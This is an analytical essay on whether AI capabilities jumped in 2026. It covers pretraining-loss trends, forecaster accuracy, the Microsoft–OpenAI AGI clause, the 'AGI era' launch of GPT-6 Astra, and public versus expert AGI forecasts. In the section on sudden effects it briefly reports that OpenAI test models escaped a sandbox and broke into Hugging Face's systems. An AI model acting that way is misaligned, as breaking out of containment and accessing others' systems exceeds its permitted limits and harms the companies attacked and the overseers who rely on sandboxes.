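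This calculation shows that steady improvement could explain the result without a jump, but it cannot prove that quality improved steadily, because any two points fit a steady trend. Astra and Fable 5.2 came out about two months apart, and the gap between them equals roughly four months of improvement at this constant rate, though Fable 5.2 was running at a high-effort setting. Mazeika and colleagues had also ranked the agents against one another, and newer agents were already producing better work than older ones in 2025, when nearly all of it still failed.

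The same caution applies to failures. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but that is little evidence of how close the models came. If they narrowly missed it, several could pass within a few months, and clients and employers would notice a much sharper change than the engineers who built the models.

### The drop in pretraining loss

The best candidate for a real break in the trend comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how a model's loss is measured at this stage, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 25 percent gives 1.39, and 50 percent gives 0.69. The model's loss,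 also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own software that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress in prediction the key to understanding progress in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the results for the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A year of progress raised the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2 percent of its previous value in the first period and 17 percent in the second. The usual scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

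AI Impacts' formula gives a rough idea of whether this counts as a discontinuity. Assume that the old trend was a straight line, that the new rate held for nine months from mid-February to mid-November 2026, and that the whole drop counts as one advance. Then

$$D = \frac{0.156 \times 0.75}{0.022} - 0.75 \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

This is less than half of the required ten years. The result depends on the rates one assumes. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as 4 to 10 times, which would put OpenAI between 2.3 and 6.8 years ahead. If one uses the average rate over the whole record (about 0.047 a year) as the normal rate, the lead shrinks to 1.7 years.

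The third assumption is also generous, because the drop came in several steps from one model to the next, which makes it a change of slope. At the new rate, OpenAI would be ten years ahead of its old trend by about October 2027, even though no single model would have made a jump that large. An unreleased OpenAI model, which METR left out of its fit, has an even lower loss.

Part of the break has a more ordinary explanation. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Another pseudonymous writer, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI tried and failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress in 2026 was largely a recovery from an unusually flat stretch.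 Anthropic's record fits this fairly well, since its loss kept falling before 2026 and Techkoll reports that METR found a less clear acceleration there. The two companies used different texts, so their loss values are not comparable.

Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

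Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in early 2026. Loss leaves out everything that models learn in the second stage of training, when developers reward them for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to think, and that this skill can improve at different times from prediction.

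In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability scores at a given loss rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models. If private models are similar, better prediction accounts for only about half of recent progress. A sevenfold acceleration in that half should still have made the combined index rise noticeably faster, unless the other half slowed down or improvements in loss take time to produce new abilities.

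### Whether forecasters were surprised

A real jump in AI progress should surprise people who extrapolate trends. Epoch AI's review covers 421 mostly junior AI professionals who forecast, in late 2024 and early 2025, where AI would be at the end of 2025. The table shows the main results. The starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was running.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
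|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in billions of dollars | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 |

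Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters expected fast progress and were about right, which is good evidence that 2025 brought no large jump on tests of this kind. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

However, the starting column does not show that the best FrontierMath score had just jumped from 2 percent to 24 percent with the announcement of o3. A forecaster who had answered a few weeks earlier would have found the task much harder.

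Forecasters made their largest error on revenue, and predicted the models' capabilities more accurately. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but even from a corrected base of about 6.4 billion dollars, the companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

Good forecasters have found 2026 harder to predict. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". She did not take the 12-hour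 figure literally, but Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had apparently made about half the progress she had predicted for the year.

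## What happened when companies declared that AGI had arrived

While forecasters were revising their dates in 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives announced that AGI was already here. Their announcements tested the argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that a company's claim to have built AGI would not be "an actionable event" and would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans.

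The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project could aim at a clear milestone because nobody can overlook a nuclear explosion and the bomb affected the war almost immediately. They think that a machine might meet some definition of AGI on a particular day, but that people would not agree on the date and no sudden social effect would follow.

### Why a declaration might change nothing

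Narayanan and Kapoor argue that before AI can affect the economy much, somebody has to turn it into useful products, workers have to learn to use them, firms have to reorganize, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to get through these steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They note that growth averaged less than 3 percent a year even during the Industrial Revolution, which transformed society because the growth lasted so long.

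Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, meaning what an AI system can do, from power, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. An AI system might have all the knowledge of a medical researcher, but it couldn't do the job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't allow. So whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work, the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter, depends partly on decisions that people have not made yet. No laboratory test can settle that when a model is released. At best, people could identify in hindsight which system mattered.

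Narayanan and Kapoor allow one possible exception, AI that improves itself. They doubt that it would accelerate without limit, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding around the same ideas would hold it back. But they admit they could be wrong and that it might have some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They treat self-improvement as separate from AGI, since a machine could meet a definition of AGI and still be far from improving itself, or the reverse.

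### Whether AI has to spread slowly

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post about an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to comparing AI to electricity. Its author thinks AI is more like social media, search engines and smartphones, which all spread within years. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 percent of working hours. The blogger replies that such surveys leave out companies that build AI models into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users.

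The objection about speed is fair, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a change that takes eight years instead of thirty still doesn't begin on the day of an announcement. The blogger also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. The blogger's main point is that a slow change can still be greater than any before it, which can be true even if declarations of AGI are useless.

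Remote work is a harder case for them. Factories that adopted electricity had to rearrange their machines before they gained much from it. A firm that hires freelancers online already has ways to send instructions, share files, and check and pay for the work. If an AI could do a freelancer's job through the same channels, the firm could switch within days. OpenAI built Astra for roughly this kind of use. Franzen (2026) notes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Astra uses ordinary browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers don't have to build a special connection to each one.

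Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, because firms will still have to evaluate the agents and fit them into their routines. The evidence so far supports their view. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent in November 2026 matched the professional on 41 percent of projects, so a client would have to check every result and find a person to do the other 59 percent. Checking would be a much smaller burden if the agent matched the professional on 99 percent of projects, and the share has risen so quickly that their argument may not hold for long.

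The blogger also doubts that people will keep using AI only as a tool. After losing to a computer at chess in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. According to the post, the person has added nothing since about 2013. If the same happens in business, firms that require human approval will be slower than their competitors and no better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect incentives to favor oversight, as they have with self-driving cars. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how serious a mistake is in each industry.

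Some effects don't require wide adoption. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Fried (2026) explains in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A single user could do great harm with such a model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people had set up the models' surroundings badly, which is a matter of power. But a much weaker model would presumably have stayed in the same sandbox. The incident is good evidence against the claim in their essay's subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden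 impacts, though it has little to do with AGI as such.

### The contract that made AGI a legal event

Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and under their agreement it could lose its rights to OpenAI's new technology once AGI arrived. A declaration of AGI therefore had very large implications for Microsoft at the time, although Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it would have none for businesses.

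The arrangement began with Microsoft's first investment, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover AGI.

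A court would have struggled to apply that definition, and the companies later agreed on a more measurable one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems were able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was based on profit rather than intelligence, though somebody would still have to judge how much the systems were able to earn.

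As long as OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had arrived, it had leverage over Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft could push to change the terms when OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, because OpenAI needed its consent. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish the restructuring by the end of 2025.

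OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms on October 28. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement, which used fixed dates where the previous one had referred to AGI.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
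| Developers' access to OpenAI's models (the API) | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The April announcement never mentions AGI. It says that the revenue payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this that the AGI clause no longer applied. The October terms for the rights to research methods also depended on the panel, which leaves a little doubt. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the AGI term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

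Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and freed OpenAI to sell through other clouds. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies decided not to rely on a result that could be disputed, and they were better off with dates that neither could argue about. LEAP, the expert panel that will vote on whether AGI has arrived, can tolerate a disputed result because it is only scoring forecasts.

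A second contract may still contain an AGI trigger. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that Amazon would pay OpenAI $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone. According to GeekWire, later filings include an event that would force Amazon to invest the rest within five business days, but its description is blacked out. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden event is not AGI, but Altman ruled out only new deals that end with AGI, and the reported milestone would release a payment. Amazon's commitment expires at the end of 2028.

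### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as its arrival, saying "I think it might be about this model." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing from The New Stack.

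Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI had declared. Franzen wrote that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI, but that Brockman personally thought "we're there". Fried reported much the same and added that Brockman left users to decide for themselves. Brockman's claim is so vague that it is very hard to refute, and since April it had also carried no legal risk. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have started a dispute with Microsoft, so OpenAI would have had to be much more certain before making one. Brockman's remark is therefore weaker evidence that Astra was AGI than the same words would have been in 2025.

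Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted his congratulations, as Revell (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he made the first in March, citing the popularity of an AI agent called OpenClaw. He had also said that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called the milestone senseless, saying AGI had already arrived for some tasks and what mattered was that AI was now profitable.

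These three statements are hard to combine into one date. Huang also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot thought he was mainly trying to sell chips. He could still be right, but he would have had the same reason to praise almost any large model trained on Nvidia's hardware.

Siegler called AGI a marketing term and complained that his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport. The consultancy Forrester accepted that Astra had reached the lowest of its four stages of AGI. Much of the disagreement arose because the term is vague, but Astra's results could also support either side. The table gives some of the scores for Astra and its predecessor from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

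| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8 | 99.9 |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9 | 88.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (tasks on a computer) | 65.7 | 72.6 |
| HealthBench Professional (health care) | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
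| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a broad index) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The first two rows suggest an extraordinary advance, while the last two show little change. On the broad index, Astra also scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7. Astra was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index as well. It was a large advance in some abilities, but OpenAI's own figures give little support to the idea that general ability jumped.

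### Two scores for the same games

The most striking result, on ARC-AGI-3, depends on the software that connects the model to the games. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1 percent. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) puts the best score then at 0.50 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running Astra. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The second setup uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense sessions that grow too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's features.

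ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort and found that the setup affected scores more than the effort level did. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup but were never below 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features. The best run with the features was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the higher score as the basis for OpenAI's talk of AGI and objects that the surrounding software (the harness) produced it. This objection is too harsh, because the software let Astra keep its own thoughts, as a human player would, but supplied no knowledge of the games. OpenAI says in a footnote that the changes did not specifically target this test. The higher score is probably the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra.

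Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent, is safer for comparing it with other models. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, but the footnote about the special setup mentions only Astra. If the other two models played under standard conditions, their scores should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still more than 30 points higher than either.

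ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games, and Astra, with OpenAI's features, needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what the best models can do. It still declined to call Astra AGI, for reasons it had given before any model did well. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even a perfect score would not prove that, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life has neither.

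ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra has not yet done. ARC Prize does not consider solving them that way sufficient for AGI.

### The three months afterward

Before the launch, OpenAI found that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity, so it delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It took these steps because it had decided in advance what to do if a model reached that level, but it had made no such plans for AGI.

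Governments also had few procedures that a declaration could trigger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review Brockman mentioned was voluntary and did not amount to approval, while Europe had no check before release. A law could require inspections once AGI arrives, but lawmakers would face the problem that Microsoft and OpenAI gave up on. The cybersecurity rating is a better model for such a law because it describes something testers can try to make the machine do.

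Financial markets are a poor measure of the announcement's effect. Investors already knew about Astra in August, when OpenAI delayed it, and OpenAI had said earlier that week that the release was close. Prices respond to surprises, so even an important model might not move them if everyone expected it. A rise in Nvidia's shares would also be weak evidence, because investors can profit from a chip boom whether or not any system is AGI.

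No mass unemployment followed in the autumn of 2026, but Astra could hardly have caused it so quickly, even if it were good enough to replace many workers. OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organizations, then to paying customers over the following days. In companies that use ChatGPT, it was off until an administrator switched it on. This is a small example of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. In a large company, the security review before switching it on might take months.

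A rough calculation shows how little of Astra's effect could appear in the statistics in that time. The survey from 2024 implied that AI raised productivity by about a quarter during the hours in which people used it. If people now use AI for 10 percent of working hours, and Astra doubles the gain in those hours from 25 to 50 percent, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 2.4 percent in total, a very large effect for a single model. But if firms took two years to make the switch, the rise in the first three months would be roughly 0.3 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in quarterly figures.

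Forecasters still treated AGI as a future event. Both of Metaculus's AGI questions stayed open, and the median date for the harder one had moved only about seven months earlier since the previous reading. AI's mathematical results that autumn could explain the shift at least as well as Brockman's remark. In October, a month after the launch, the investor Nathan Benaich still listed "AGI 2027" among his predictions for the coming year.

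One of the autumn's most important achievements, the Navier–Stokes proof, came from an internal OpenAI model that the public could not use. The talk of AGI was about Astra, which was publicly available.

The quiet autumn outside mathematics is evidence about AGI's effects only if Astra was AGI. Someone who believes that AGI will transform society within months can say that Astra fell short of it. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can say that Astra met some definitions of AGI and that this changed little, as they predicted. Both would have expected three uneventful months, so those months don't favor either view. They count only against believing both that Astra was AGI and that AGI brings immediate upheaval, which is roughly what "AGI has arrived" suggests to someone who knows the phrase from films.

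Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim has held up better. Once Microsoft and OpenAI had replaced their clause, the announcement gave outsiders almost no reason to act beyond what Astra's test results had already given them. An employer could learn more about whether Astra could do his accounts by testing it for an afternoon than from Brockman's opinion. The broader claim, that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects, is still unsettled, and the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against it.

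### Four percent growth

Researchers can avoid the argument about Astra by asking people to forecast economic growth on the assumption that AI will advance quickly. In a study from March 2026, economists and other respondents forecast annual growth of only about 4 percent under that assumption. Such growth would double the economy in about 18 years, which would be excellent for a rich country, but it is far below the 19 percent a year in Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

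It is also well below the standard that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, he dismissed claims of AGI in 2025 as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real measure of success would be a world economy growing by 10 percent a year. At that rate, the economy would grow to about 2.6 times its size in ten years, compared with about 1.5 times at 4 percent. Companies can't pass Nadella's test by training on the questions, but it would be met only after the change was well under way.

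The respondents who forecast 4 percent were told to assume rapid AI progress and had to judge how much more the economy would produce as a result, so forecasters' habit of underestimating AI is not a good reason to dismiss their figure. Economists know a great deal about how slowly earlier inventions raised output, and many probably relied on that history. If so, their forecast rests on the same premise as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and adds little independent support for it. Both would underestimate the effect on output if AI could take over remote work through the channels that firms already use.

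Even a real acceleration in growth could be hard to date. If annual growth rose from 3 to 4 percent, the economy would be about 1 percent larger than otherwise after a year, and 10 percent larger after ten years. Economists might need several years of data to be confident that anything had changed, and by then firms would have used so many models that nobody could credit the change to one of them.

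## What the public expects, and how it responds to dates

In 2017 and 2018, members of the public expected human-level AI decades sooner than researchers did. In 2026, they expected a more modest advance to arrive seven years later than experts did. The public may have become more skeptical, but the surveys also differed in who answered and what they were asked.

### Decades ahead of the researchers

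In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked experts and non-experts when a computer would do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The experts were 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists. The non-experts were 548 readers of an online article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article ended with an invitation to take the survey. The table gives each group's median year for three levels of probability.

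| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |

Eighty-five percent of the readers had a degree, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They had also just read about a machine's victory and about forecasts of which jobs computers might take over, which may have made human-level AI seem closer. The groups disagreed much less about particular jobs. On average, the non-experts thought 36.5 of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, while the AI experts thought 31.1 were.

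Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and got an even earlier date. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their 2019 report, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the chance reached 50 percent in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

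Part of this gap could come from the definitions. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that beat the median human at "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today", while the researchers had to consider every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain a 35-year gap. They cited a 2017 pilot study in which Americans also gave early dates, and said it used the researchers' definition. But the wording they print, about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", sets a much easier standard to meet, so the pilot doesn't support their argument.

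In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 about machines able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance of such machines by 2060, so the looser definition hardly changed the date. Walsh had also found a gap of 22 years when everyone answered the same question.

Some of the public's answers may not have been forecasts. People who have no idea whether something will happen often call it fifty-fifty. The earliest date Zhang and Dafoe offered was ten years away, so anyone who answered "50 percent" out of ignorance counted as expecting these machines within about ten years. If the earliest date had been 20 years away, the same person would have counted as expecting them within about 20. The median answer for the earliest date was 54 percent, which is what we would see if many people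 answered this way, though it doesn't prove they did.

It is now late 2026, the year the public predicted, and machines still fall short of doing almost all economically relevant tasks, many of which are physical. The researchers' date has not held up well either. Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 it had moved from 2061 to 2047. If machines that meet the public's definition arrive before the middle of 2043, the public's guess of 2026 will have been closer than the researchers' original guess of 2061.

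### Seven years behind the experts

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, also surveys members of the public. In April and May 2026, everyone forecast how AI would do on METR's time-horizon test, which measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. The institute asked about tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. The last column of the table shows the level each group expects AI to reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8.

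| Group | Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | Year for eight-hour tasks | Expected level in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.25 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7.89 |

The three groups almost agreed about 2026 but diverged after that. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median member of the public expected it to double to three hours in about eight months. At that pace, reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or about a year, but the public's median answers put the two milestones more than ten years apart. For both answers to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen from eight months to about seven years. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, though a much smaller one.

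*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to talk to the public about AI risk, mentions one possible reason, which is that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, often because they extend it in a straight line. That can't be the whole explanation, because a straight line from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029, eight years before the public's date.

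More likely, many people answered the two questions separately. For the near date, they could start from the current record, but for the distant one they had only a general feeling about how long such things take. Even the near forecast was too cautious. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Whether opinion reversed

It is easier to tell whether the public has changed its mind relative to experts by comparing only studies that asked both groups the same question. A third such study came between Walsh's and LEAP's. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024, asking when AI would be able to perceive and feel things from its own point of view.

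| Year of survey | Milestone | Public's median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Most human professions | 2039 | 2061 |
| 2024 | AI with subjective experience | 2050 | 2050 |
| 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2037 | 2030 |

The public's dates go from 22 years earlier than the experts' in the top row to seven years later in the bottom row, but each row is about a different milestone. Almost anyone can imagine a machine doing a job, whereas few people outside the field know what it takes for AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks. Nobody has much expertise in machine feelings, which may be why the two groups gave the same date for that milestone. However, the median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that AI would never have subjective experience, compared with 10 percent for the median researcher.

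Researchers have also brought their dates forward since 2017, which would have closed part of the gap with the public even if public expectations had not changed.

A poll from autumn 2025 is the best evidence against a simple reversal. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults after giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Half a year later, LEAP's public sample expected AI to be able to do eight-hour software tasks in 2037. Expert-level AI could presumably do an ordinary day of a programmer's work, so the same person could hardly hold both expectations.

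Different people took the two surveys, and a campaign group's descriptions may have made advanced AI sound close. The surveys were only half a year apart, so the ten-year difference between their results is unlikely to mean that people changed their minds. The public seems to give earlier dates for AI in general than for specific technical achievements. Asking a new sample of Americans Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 question would be a better test.

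### Two years away, or never

The public's dates depend on the wording of the question at least as much as the researchers' do. In its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), the Sentience Institute asked Americans when three kinds of AI would exist. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives the median answers as two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The institute deliberately left the three terms undefined to find out how people understood them.

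Respondents apparently did not take AGI to mean what researchers usually mean by it, since an AI that matches people at most intellectual work can't arrive three years before human-level AI. Some may have thought "general" meant versatile but still inferior to people. Others may have had no clear idea and just meant "soon".

The Future of Life Institute's results support that second reading. In 2023, the median American expected AGI in two years, or 2025. In late 2025, about half of Americans expected expert-level AI in two years, or 2027. The expected wait for superhuman AI was five years both times. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different terms, but it suggests that people say "two years" more to mean "soon" than to name a date. A person can give that answer every year without noticing that an earlier forecast has failed.

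In Sweden, most respondents said a comparable milestone would never come. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. Respondents first said whether AI would bring about each of six developments, and those who said yes chose a period. The table combines the periods into two.

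| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
| AI doing all types of jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

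Among the 28 percent of the paper's Swedish respondents who expected AI that can do all jobs, the median answer was that it would arrive in 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. Only about a fifth chose "more than 20 years". These data don't support the abstract's claim that Swedes projected AGI, the paper's term for such AI, more than 20 years ahead.

In the United States, Zhang and Dafoe's median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an 88 percent chance by 2068, while seven in ten Swedes said something similar would never happen. Swedes may really be more skeptical, but the form of the question probably explains part of the difference. A Swede who gave such AI a 40 percent chance had to answer that it would not happen, and was then counted as saying "never", while an American with the same belief could answer 40 percent.

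The Swedish question was also about jobs, while the American one was about tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers gave a much later date for occupations than for tasks. Whatever makes researchers more skeptical about occupations may also affect the public.

The Swedish answers are more informative when compared with one another, because the same people answered all six questions in the same form. About 41 percent expected a very large rise in unemployment, but only 28 percent expected AI that could do every job. So at least one Swede in eight expects mass unemployment without any machine that meets this definition of AGI. The gap is larger for the next ten years, when 28 percent expect the rise in unemployment and 13 percent expect the AI. These people seem to expect AI's social effects to begin well before the threshold, which is closer to a gradual process than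 a single event. The survey doesn't show how suddenly they expect unemployment to rise.

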